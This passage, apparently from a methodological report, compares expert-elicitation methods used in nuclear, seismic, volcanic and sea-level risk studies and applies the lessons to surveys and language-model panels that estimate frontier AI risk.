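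None of the five plants studied has had a severe accident, so nobody can check the panels' answers against events. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, a paper from Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories and the University of Southern California, calls the formal process one of the study's major contributions. That claim is fair as a description of how carefully the NRC recorded its experts' reasoning, but it isn't evidence that their judgments were right.

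### Comparing operator errors in pairs

Reactor studies also need probabilities for human error, such as an operator failing to start a pump. The NRC had few records of how often such errors happened, so it funded a test of whether experts could supply the numbers. In *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984) asked 19 instructors for one type of reactor to judge errors in 35 tasks, 15 broad and 20 more specific. The instructors compared every pair of tasks within each set and marked which error was more likely, then estimated each probability directly.

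The instructors judged only which of two errors was likelier, while experts who use AHP also say how many times likelier it is. The analyst works out the distance between two errors from how often people disagree about them. If 15 of 20 experts think that error 1 is likelier than error 2, the proportion is 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of 0.67 in a table of the normal distribution. If 19 of 20 think so, the distance is 1.64. Averaging an error's distances from all the others gives its position on a scale. The method assumes that experts disagree most about errors that are close together.

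These positions have no fixed zero or unit, so they don't show whether the most likely error happens once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. To get probabilities, the analyst needs at least two reference tasks whose probabilities come from another source. Comer and colleagues found that the positions matched the logarithm of the probability better than the probability itself. If three errors are equally spaced on the scale and the analyst has reference values for the first and the last, a logarithmic fit makes the middle error's probability the geometric mean of those two values.

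| Reference values | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 and 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The experts' comparisons are the same in both rows, but the probability of error 2 is three times as high in the first.

Comer and colleagues had this problem when they used only two reference tasks, because one extreme value could shift all the other estimates. The results tended to fall below the instructors' uncertainty bounds when the reference values came from the instructors' own direct estimates, and above them when the values came from a standard handbook on human reliability. Using four reference tasks greatly reduced the effect. Reference values from simulator exercises caused a different problem: they covered such a narrow range that they pushed the other estimates closer together.

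The logarithms of the comparison and direct estimates had a correlation of 0.94 for the broad tasks and 0.89 for the specific ones. For the specific tasks, the direct estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the handbook. Comer and colleagues give the correlation between the comparisons and the handbook as 0.57 in a table but 0.40 in the text. These correlations show that the methods put the errors in a similar order with similar spacing, but not that the probabilities are at the right level, because changing the two reference values shifts or stretches all the logarithms together and leaves the correlation the same.

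The instructors rarely contradicted themselves. On a scale where 1 means no circular preferences, almost all of them scored between 0.8 and 1. They agreed with each other less. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, they scored between 0.50 and 0.59 for the comparisons and about 0.4 for the direct estimates. They felt that their comparisons were more accurate than their direct estimates. Comer and colleagues still preferred direct estimation, mainly because it is quicker and needs only about six experts instead of ten or twelve. In half an hour, an instructor could estimate all 35 probabilities with their bounds, or make about 100 comparisons, which is enough for only 15 tasks. The study couldn't test accuracy because nobody knew the real error rates.

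AHP weights have no reference values, so no outside measurement determines how far apart they should be. An AI risk panel that compared the probabilities of incidents could do better by including some incidents whose frequency is known, preferably four or more spread over the whole range. Comer and colleagues also describe, but didn't test, a technique closer to AHP in which experts say how many times likelier one error is than another. In theory this technique requires only one known probability, but any mistake in that probability would carry over to every estimate.

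### Two earthquake studies of the same sites

In the 1980s two organisations calculated earthquake hazard for nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. They estimated how often the ground at each site would shake harder than a given level. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did this for the NRC at 69 sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works for the electricity industry, covered most of the same sites. Livermore questioned its experts individually and combined their answers. EPRI had teams of earth scientists judge where earthquakes might start, while its own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

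The two studies' mean hazard estimates differed significantly at most sites, although their medians were much closer. The NRC notes that experts within each study also differed significantly. A single high estimate can raise the mean well above the median. In a hypothetical panel, four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, which is about 20 times higher.

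The gap affected policy, and several follow-up studies did not fully explain it. In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its seven members, Budnitz and colleagues, concluded that the gap came mostly from procedure rather than earth science. According to a National Academies review, the NRC also thought a main reason was how the studies had obtained experts' input.

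SSHAC's guidance sets out four levels of study. At the first three, a person or small team called the technical integrator reviews the evidence and builds the distribution, with more help from other experts at each level. Level 4 adds a formal panel and a "technical facilitator/integrator", usually two or three people, who run the discussion and take responsibility for the result.

The panel members first study the same data and question the advocates of each model. Then, as impartial evaluators, they give their own best estimates and say how uncertain they are. Next, each member estimates what the whole community of specialists would think if they all had the same information. The integrators use both sets of answers to construct a distribution for the community, show it to the panel and defend it to outside reviewers.

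The guidance leaves some room for abuse. Organisers can remove a panel member who insists on a single model, for having become an advocate. That is reasonable if the member ignores the data, but a member with good reasons for rejecting the other models could look much the same.

### Why SSHAC prefers debate to scores

Budnitz and colleagues wanted to avoid the question "Who is the best expert?", because any answer would be hard to defend before regulators. Unlike Cooke, they wanted the final distribution to represent the range of opinion among informed specialists, with each view weighted by its credibility in that community. A calibration score doesn't show how many colleagues share an expert's view.

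SSHAC treats a panel as a sample of the wider expert community. Budnitz and colleagues accept equal weights if the panel members have all seen the same data and models, are equally credible, and fairly represent that community. They expect thorough discussion to create these conditions in most cases.

The integrator can reduce an outlier's weight when the panel over-represents that expert's view. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity could strike throughout the northwestern United States. In a panel of five, equal weighting would give this opinion a weight of 1/5. If the expert admits that only one specialist in a hundred would agree, Budnitz and colleagues would reduce the weight to 1/100. In the invented panel, that changes the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

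They see no need for such a correction if an opinion hardly affects the result, which is often true of unusually low estimates. If the fifth expert had said 1 in 10 million, the mean would have been only a fifth lower than if everyone had said 1 in 100,000. This saves effort, but it leads integrators to challenge alarming outliers more often than reassuring ones. A panel on AI risk that copied the rule would tend to do the same.

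The committee tried out its approach in two workshops on ground motion. The experts still disagreed about which single model they would choose, but they gave similar weights to the full range of models. One participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." Budnitz and colleagues acknowledge that experts can agree on how to represent the community's views more easily than on the science, so such agreement is weak evidence about earthquakes.

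The NRC has made SSHAC part of its regulatory practice. Its rules require plants to account for uncertainty in the earthquake they must be able to survive and still shut down safely, and the NRC describes the SSHAC report as a response to such requirements. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* now replaces the older versions for new studies and gives more detailed guidance on Level 3. Cost limits the use of the full procedure, and the National Academies reviewers expected that only major critical facilities would ever pay for it.

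### The dispute over PEGASOS

Switzerland applied Level 4 to its four nuclear plant sites in PEGASOS, one of the largest earthquake hazard studies in the world. The plant operators' association, swissnuclear, paid for the study, which ended in 2004.

Before the report was public, Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, published a paper attacking the method and the results. Musson, Toro and colleagues replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (2005) that Klügel had misunderstood the role of uncertainty. They also said that his supposed validation exercises were only separate hazard calculations, which could not show whether PEGASOS was right. The journal printed a reply to their comment in the same issue.

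Both sides had a stake in the outcome. A higher hazard estimate can force a plant to pay for expensive improvements. Several of Musson's co-authors had worked on PEGASOS, and one of them, Kevin Coppersmith, had been a member of SSHAC. Observations could not easily settle the argument, because a few centuries of earthquake records provide little evidence about shaking that occurs once in ten thousand years. Calibration questions about the shaking from the next moderate earthquakes would at least have given both sides answers they could check.

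Swissnuclear then paid for a second study. According to ENSI (2016), the Swiss nuclear regulator, the study was meant to use new data and methods and to address some of ENSI's comments on the first study. The experts worked from 2008 to 2013, again at Level 4. Swissnuclear (2024) says the project aimed for stable, long-lasting results that would give the regulator confidence in the process.

In swissnuclear (2015), the leaders of both projects then complained that ENSI's review team had not followed the work continuously. They said the reviewers had therefore missed many of the experts' exchanges and wrongly concluded that the project hadn't followed the SSHAC process properly. Even with a large, well-documented panel, the regulator still had to choose between experts. When ENSI set the official hazard values in 2016, it replaced the project's model of earthquake sources with one from the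 Swiss Seismological Service.

### Forecasting a volcano on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in July 1995. According to lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, the scientists wanted a formal way of giving advice because a volcanic crisis on Guadeloupe in 1976 had ended in criticism and recriminations. They adopted a procedure that originated in work for the European Space Agency and became Cooke's Classical Model.

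*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes the work that followed. In June 1997 a flow of hot gas and rock killed 19 people. The first comprehensive risk assessment came that December, and a committee of scientists later repeated it about every six months. By 2014 the island's population had fallen from about 12,000 to just over 4,000.

At each assessment, the experts reviewed the latest monitoring data and gave probabilities for 10 to 30 possible events, usually over the next year. In one example from Aspinall (2013), *Expert Elicitation Case Histories*, the committee gave a 34% probability (interval 6% to 66%) that the next significant development would be a return of flowing lava. The analysts weighted the answers with the Classical Model, then used a simulation to calculate each resident's yearly chance of being killed and the chance of an accident with many deaths.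 If something significant happened at the volcano, the forecasts expired and the experts had to make new ones.

This is one of the few cases in which researchers have compared elicited forecasts with what later happened. Aspinall and Wadge scored 110 of the committee's probabilities with the Brier skill score. The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The skill score is

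skill = 1 − (forecast's Brier score / baseline's Brier score),

so a positive result means that the forecast beat the baseline. Of the 75 probabilities that concerned life-threatening events, 83% had positive scores.

How impressive this is depends on the baseline, which Aspinall and Wadge describe only as "uninformed". Against a baseline of 50% for every event, the 34% forecast would score 0.54 if the lava didn't return and −0.74 if it did. But someone who gave every rare disaster a probability of 40% would also get a positive score whenever one didn't happen. The committee scored its own forecasts, and many of the 75 were not independent tests because they concerned the same hazards at the same volcano. Aspinall and Wadge don't compare the results with what equal weights would have given, so their figures are evidence that the committee's forecasts were useful, but not that scoring the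 experts improved them.

The effect on decisions is also hard to trace. Aspinall and Wadge say that few if any changes to the exclusion zones can be directly linked to specific advice from the committee, although most were consistent with it. The local observatory gave the day-to-day advice, and the authorities didn't tell the committee the reasons for their decisions. Some later flows travelled further towards populated areas and could easily have hurt people if the authorities had not restricted access. When Aspinall and Wadge wrote, the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

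The committee kept its basic method from 1997 onward so that people could compare successive assessments. Changing the method could have changed the risk estimates even if the volcano had stayed the same, which would have confused the public and officials. Sheldrake (2017) shows one way to improve a forecast without discarding earlier work, which is to combine experts' judgments with the volcano's history and monitoring data in a single statistical model.

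The scientists left it to others to decide how much volcanic risk was tolerable. They could estimate that someone in a given zone had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed within a year, but neither Montserrat nor anywhere else had an agreed limit to compare that with.

### Sea-level rise from ice sheets

Climate scientists took up the Classical Model because their computer models could not reliably predict how fast ice in Greenland and Antarctica would flow into the sea. For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets* (2013), the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked specialists how much each ice sheet would add to sea level and weighted their answers by performance on calibration questions. The combined median for 2100 was 29 centimetres, and the 95th percentile was 84 centimetres. Cooke, writing for Resources (2016), says that using calibration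 questions overcame other scientists' "healthy suspicion" of expert judgment.

In 2015 Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal objected that Bamber and Aspinall had said too little about how strongly the experts disagreed. They also found that the result depended on assumptions the experts had never been asked about, such as the shape of the distributions. They reanalysed the same answers with a method that kept the disagreement visible, and got a high-end estimate of 53 centimetres instead of 84, with a range of 38 to 77 for the middle half of expert opinion. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke defended their approach in 2016 and examined the problems with the alternative.

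Part of the gap is because disagreement widens a linear pool, so a few experts who think very large losses of ice are possible can greatly raise its 95th percentile. Keeping the experts' estimates separate shows what a typical expert thinks and how much the others differ. The pool is more useful to a city that needs one figure for its sea wall, but the engineers should know that another reasonable method would lower that figure by 31 centimetres.

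Bamber, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues published a larger study in 2019, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. In two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain, about twenty specialists estimated how snowfall, melting and the flow of ice would change under two levels of warming, and how closely these processes were linked. Allowing for the links raised the estimates by about 15%. The table gives the ice sheets' estimated contribution to sea level by 2100.

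| Study | Warming | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2019 | 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 2019 | 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Bamber and colleagues added the expansion of warmer water and the melting of smaller glaciers, and estimated a total sea-level rise of 62 to 238 centimetres (90% range) with 5°C of warming. They advised planners to consider rises of more than two metres. Cooke and colleagues found that an expert's weight in this elicitation could depend entirely on the choice of calibration questions.

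The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used the 2019 results in its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021 but kept them out of its main projections. For very high emissions, its likely range for total sea-level rise by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. A second range, labelled "low confidence", draws partly on the elicitation and goes up to 1.60 metres. In the summary for policymakers, the IPCC says it can't rule out a rise approaching two metres.

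Separate ranges let readers see how much of the risk estimate depends on expert judgment. The developers of an AI classification could do the same by publishing one level based on measured capabilities and another that also includes experts' estimates of dangers nobody has measured yet.

### Importance weights and lone dissenters

The experts on these panels estimated how much hydrogen a core would release or how much ice would reach the sea, and a model then calculated how much each of these mattered. No panel had to judge how important hydrogen was compared with a broken pipe, or Greenland compared with Antarctica. Experts in SSHAC studies do assign weights, such as 0.6 to one ground-motion model and 0.4 to another, but these weights express how credible the models are, and recordings of later earthquakes can provide evidence for or against that judgment.

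An AI panel could treat the factual part of the weight on autonomy the same way, by estimating how many additional damaging cyberattacks would occur if models could work unaided for forty days instead of ten.

SSHAC and the Classical Model differ most in how they treat an expert who disagrees with everyone else, such as the member of the invented earthquake panel who said 1 in 1,000. A SSHAC integrator would ask how many informed colleagues share this view. An analyst using the Classical Model would look at the expert's calibration score and might give the opinion all the weight or none. If the dissenter is right, SSHAC will understate the danger until colleagues change their minds. The Classical Model may let one mistaken person decide the result because they were lucky on ten calibration questions.

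SSHAC's approach also needs an informed community that a panel can represent, and it isn't clear who belongs to that community for frontier AI. Employees of AI companies have seen unreleased models, security officials may know about undisclosed attacks, and academics may have fewer conflicts of interest. The organisers could change the result by deciding which of these groups count as informed, much as the designers of a weighted score can change the score by splitting a factor.

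A panel doesn't have to choose between the two methods before it meets, because it can ask each member for a private estimate, a guess at what informed colleagues would say, and answers to some calibration questions. The guess takes little extra time and shows whether dissenters know they are in a minority. A dissenter who knows this and can explain what the others have missed deserves a longer hearing than one who expected the others to agree.

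## Expert elicitation studies of frontier AI risk

Researchers who study frontier AI have borrowed Delphi rounds, uncertainty ranges and simulation from these older fields. They have used calibration questions much less, so most of their figures show what experts believe but not how accurate those beliefs are.

### 272 experts on 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 finished all three rounds. Experts judged only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied by risk, with 34 for environmental harm and 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, with each point representing a 1%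 chance of that level of harm by 2030. They rated each risk under two scenarios, one without new safeguards against AI risks and one with "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards.

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, scored from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic harm). "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" are races between developers or states that lead to unsafe releases.

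| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

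Without new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the averages might be from the truth.

A developer of a classification could use the same respondents' answers to produce different weights for these five risks. Weighting them in proportion to average severity would give each risk about 20%. Weighting them in proportion to the chance of catastrophe would give weights ranging from 14% for false information to 24% for dangerous capabilities.

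The chance of catastrophe is a better guide than average severity, which treats the steps between levels as equal when they are not. "Substantial" harm, the middle level, means a loss of $1 million to $100 million, while catastrophic harm starts at $100 billion. If experts are certain that one risk will cause substantial harm, and split their points evenly between negligible and catastrophic harm for another, both risks have an average severity of 3. But the first would cost at most $100 million, and the second at least $50 billion on average.

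Overlap in the list of risks can also distort the weighting. The researchers acknowledge that an AI model that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A scheme that added up the weights of all 24 risks would count this danger twice.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, so it has to equate amounts of different harms. It counts more than a million deaths as catastrophic, and also a loss of $100 billion, which equates one death with a loss of $100,000. One level down, "severe" harm starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which equates one death with a loss of $1 million.

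In the pilot version, catastrophic losses started at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. After six experts tried out the survey while thinking aloud, the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, partly because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change was sensible, but the "severe" level still ends at $10 billion, so an expert who expects a loss of $50 billion has no level to put it in.

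The organisers had to make these value judgments before anyone could answer, and every probability in the table depends on them. The researchers say the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks across the 10% line. They suggest a separate Delphi study to settle the scale. That study would be worth doing, but AI experts have no special authority on what a life is worth, so the panel should preferably include members of the public.

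### Three rounds with the old answers filled in

Between rounds, experts saw charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments, and an AI-generated summary of the comments. The survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers. This saved time but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, and people in Delphi studies already tend to stick to their first answers.

The supplement has fourteen files, covering matters such as the experts' backgrounds and comments, but none compares the rounds. Readers can't tell whether feedback changed the estimates a lot, pulled them together or had almost no effect, though the researchers have published their data, so others may be able to work this out. The definition of consensus also varies. For ratings of who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it, 90% of answers must be within one point of the median. The main text also requires more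 than 60% to be exactly on the median, while the supplement requires only more than 50%. The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity, and they report that experts' severity estimates differed most on the chance of catastrophe.

### Eighth by concern, twentieth by severity

The researchers also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that worried them most. Only 26.8% chose the top-ranked risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th out of 24 in these choices, but 20th by average severity.

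Part of the gap may come from who answered. Everyone could pick any risk as a top concern, but only self-declared specialists rated its severity. The researchers also suggest that experts may care about things the severity scale leaves out. For example, someone might worry about overreliance because it affects many people slightly, which a scale based on deaths and dollars would barely capture. Whatever the reason, asking experts what worries them most will produce different weights from asking them how large the harm would be.

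### Beliefs and frequencies

In a footnote, the researchers say that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies." They reasonably caution that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that each person rated the risks closest to their own work. Earlier research also found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than do superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests.

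Other passages are less cautious. The discussion section says that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable", a comparison that makes sense only if the 10% is roughly right. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, states in large type that 18 of the 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, though the sentence underneath attributes the figure to the experts.

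The overall chance of catastrophe implied by the panel's answers depends heavily on how correlated the risks are. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the catastrophes would all happen together, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. The researchers point out that the risks are probably correlated and that they didn't ask for the overall probability. Organisers of future panels should ask for it, because they could then point out contradictions in an expert's answers without knowing the true probability. For example, an expert can't consistently give many risks a 10% chance but put the overall chance at 5%.

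The panel's forecasts could in principle be scored in September 2030, but this will be hard because the probabilities apply to a world with no new safeguards or to one with a loosely described set of them, and experts may have imagined different safeguards. People could also disagree about whether an outcome such as a "global loss of privacy" had occurred.

### Models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked experts much narrower questions. The team, led by SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates expected yearly harm as

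*H* = *N* × *f* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ) × *D*,

where *N* is the number of attackers, *f* is how many attacks each one attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attack, and each *p* is the probability that one step of the attack succeeds if the previous steps did. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

If 100 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by half each, the harm rises to about $169 million. As in the nuclear and ice-sheet studies, the formula determines how much each factor counts, so nearly all the experts' judgments are about facts.

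For one model, which covered ransomware attacks on smaller companies, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. They did this twice under the IDEA protocol, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between.

The capability levels came from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. Cybench contains 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench is based on 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts read a description of a task and estimated each factor, assuming that attackers had an AI model that could solve this task but nothing harder. Once a panel has done this for a series of tasks, an analyst can use a new model's score to look up the estimated harm without consulting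 the experts again.

A simulation then combined the answers by repeatedly picking an expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. Picking experts at random gives all nine equal weight, and using one expert's values in each draw preserves any tendency to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. The resulting distribution was so skewed that its mean was above the middle half of the results, so a few very high draws contributed a lot to the expected harm, as a lone pessimist does on an earthquake panel.

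Murray and colleagues had no true values to compare the experts' answers with, but they checked whether the answers made sense. They reasoned that an expert far from the group's average should usually give a wider range, and measured the correlation between distance from the average and width of range. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third of the value for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer for every task on one factor, however hard the task was. Both cases look like mistakes that a facilitator could have raised. The correlation is harder to interpret, because an expert who knows something the others don't would be right to give a narrow range far from the average.

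No data connect benchmark scores to the success of real attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of each step, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder.

### Two groups, two answers

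An earlier pilot shows how discussion can change such estimates. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with the help of an AI model. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts worked in two online groups through five Cybench tasks, from easy to hard, with 15 minutes for each. Each group held its own discussions under the IDEA protocol.

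Two experts left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two others who misunderstood the question. That left three people in Group A and two in Group B for the harder tasks. The table shows the averages for three of the tasks, calculated from the published answers.

| Hardest task the AI model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion |
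|---|---|---|---|
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 43%, 42% | 27%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40%, 39% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 52%, 58% | 34%, 33% |

On the hardest of these tasks, Group A's answers narrowed from 40–60% before the discussion to 55–60% after it, and Group B's two members ended up with the same answer. But the gap between the groups grew from 18 percentage points to 25. An organiser who had run only one group would have seen its members converge and had no reason to suspect that another group would converge on a different answer. The average of the five final answers is 48%, which is 7 points below the lowest answer in Group A and 15 above Group B's.

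The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI model that solves hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than the exercises, so solving them proves little. This is a factual disagreement that an experiment could largely settle. Five people are far too few for the percentages to mean much, but the pilot demonstrates well Dalkey's proposal to give the same task to two panels that don't communicate.

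The order of the tasks may also have influenced the answers, since some participants said they felt pushed to raise their estimate with each harder task. Others asked how well defended the target was and whether the AI model solved the task every time or just once, and they answered with different assumptions. Presenting the tasks in random order and defining these conditions beforehand would fix both problems with little effort.

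### How well AI experts have forecast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters forecast long-term dangers to humanity and nearer-term events, including some about AI. Its follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), compared the nearer-term forecasts with what had happened.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four questions about AI performance, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

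On this evidence, specialists deserve somewhat more trust than superforecasters about how fast AI improves, though neither group deserves much. But the evidence comes from only four related questions, all about capability. People can underestimate how quickly AI models improve and still overestimate how much harm will follow, because harm also depends on attackers, defenders and regulators. The tournament results are a good reason to distrust any panel's forecast of what models will be able to do in three years, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the 272 experts' probabilities of catastrophe are too high or too low.

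### Language models as panellists

Murray and colleagues could only manage to get 50 estimates from each of nine experts, so they used simulated experts for the other eight cyber models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, five written personas with different specialities and prompted it to give estimates as each one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

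On the ransomware model, which both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. For example, halving the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack reduces the total to an eighth. In the simulation, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

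For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the models suggest that the best AI of October 2025 increased expected harm. For espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, they suggest that it reduced harm. Murray and colleagues trace part of this odd result to the ranges the simulated experts gave. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6,

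where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose the estimate without AI has a low of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a high of 100. The mean is 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps a little might answer 8, 11 and 16, which has a mean of 11.3. The most likely value has gone up, but the expected harm has halved because the range has lost its long upper tail. Human experts can make the same mistake. An analyst can catch it by showing them the mean that their three numbers imply.

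In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score at a time from the published results of three security benchmarks (Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym) and asked a panel of five personas to estimate it from the rest. With the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

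These are good results on real calibration questions, which the human panels on AI risk were never given, but three details limit what they prove. Each persona answered only once, so the test didn't measure the value of Delphi rounds. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, and restoring the agents' names recovered most of the skill. The panel's estimates therefore seem to have relied mainly on prior information about each agent's general ability, which would be missing for an unreleased model. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outscored every agent shown to the panel. The same situation arises in risk classification whenever a company builds a new best model.

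The simulated experts were also overconfident, or at least their ranges were too narrow to be treated as 90% intervals. The ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then used simulated panels to repeat three human-expert studies: the malware pilot, the ransomware panel and the 2019 elicitation on ice sheets. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities and differed most on distant forecasts and open-ended counts. One gap in the ransomware study came from an ambiguous question and closed when Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording and asked it again. An advantage of simulated panels over human ones is that analysts can repeat a question within minutes. But if analysts look for ambiguities only where simulated and human experts disagree, agreement will rise even on questions where the humans were wrong.

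The ice-sheet comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The study came out in 2019 and the models' training data go up to 2024 or later, so the models could have memorised the panel's projections. Lorenz and Fritz argue that the projections reach to 2300, beyond anything the models could have memorised, but this only rules out memorising the actual sea level.

### Scoring the models, and the circularity problem

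Cooke-style performance weighting would be easier with language models than with people. The three benchmarks in Lorenz and Fritz's test provide 73 hidden scores, and a model can estimate all of them in an afternoon without fatigue. An analyst could calculate calibration scores for several companies' models and weight the models accordingly. Lorenz and Fritz instead averaged the personas, and for the ice sheets they used Cooke's method with equal weights.

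Weighting the personas of one model would achieve little, because they share the same training and probably most of the same errors. Murray and colleagues found that their five personas disagreed less than the human experts did, and suspect that the personas were too similar. Weighting models from different companies makes more sense, but each weight would apply to only one version of a model, and developers replace versions every few months. The 73 questions are also closely related, so they provide much less information than 73 independent questions would.

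The best evidence that language models can forecast comes from contests on real events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. For questions about the next three months, there is now about as much reason to trust the best bots as professional forecasters. But the chance that attackers succeed at a given level of AI capability is a different kind of quantity because, as Lorenz and Fritz point out, no single event can confirm or refute it.

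A further objection is that using AI to judge AI risk is circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for the cyber risk models, and its own Cybench score helped define the "state of the art" whose danger was being measured, so it was estimating how much harm attackers could do with a system like itself. There is no sign that this biased the answers, but the simulated panel gave lower estimates than the human one, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth. A company that used its own model to decide that model's risk level would have an obvious conflict of interest, even if nobody intended to influence the result.

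Training data can also make simulated elicitation circular. A language model is trained on papers by the experts it is supposed to stand in for, so its agreement with them is partly repetition. If five personas repeat a common mistake from the literature, they look like independent support for it. Human experts can share such a mistake too, so both need testing against outcomes that were in neither the model's training data nor the experts' reading. Until someone has done that for questions about harm, simulated experts are best used to test question wording and find contradictions before a human panel meets.

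### Calibration questions for AI risk

The field could supply several kinds of calibration question. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source | Example | Wait for the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
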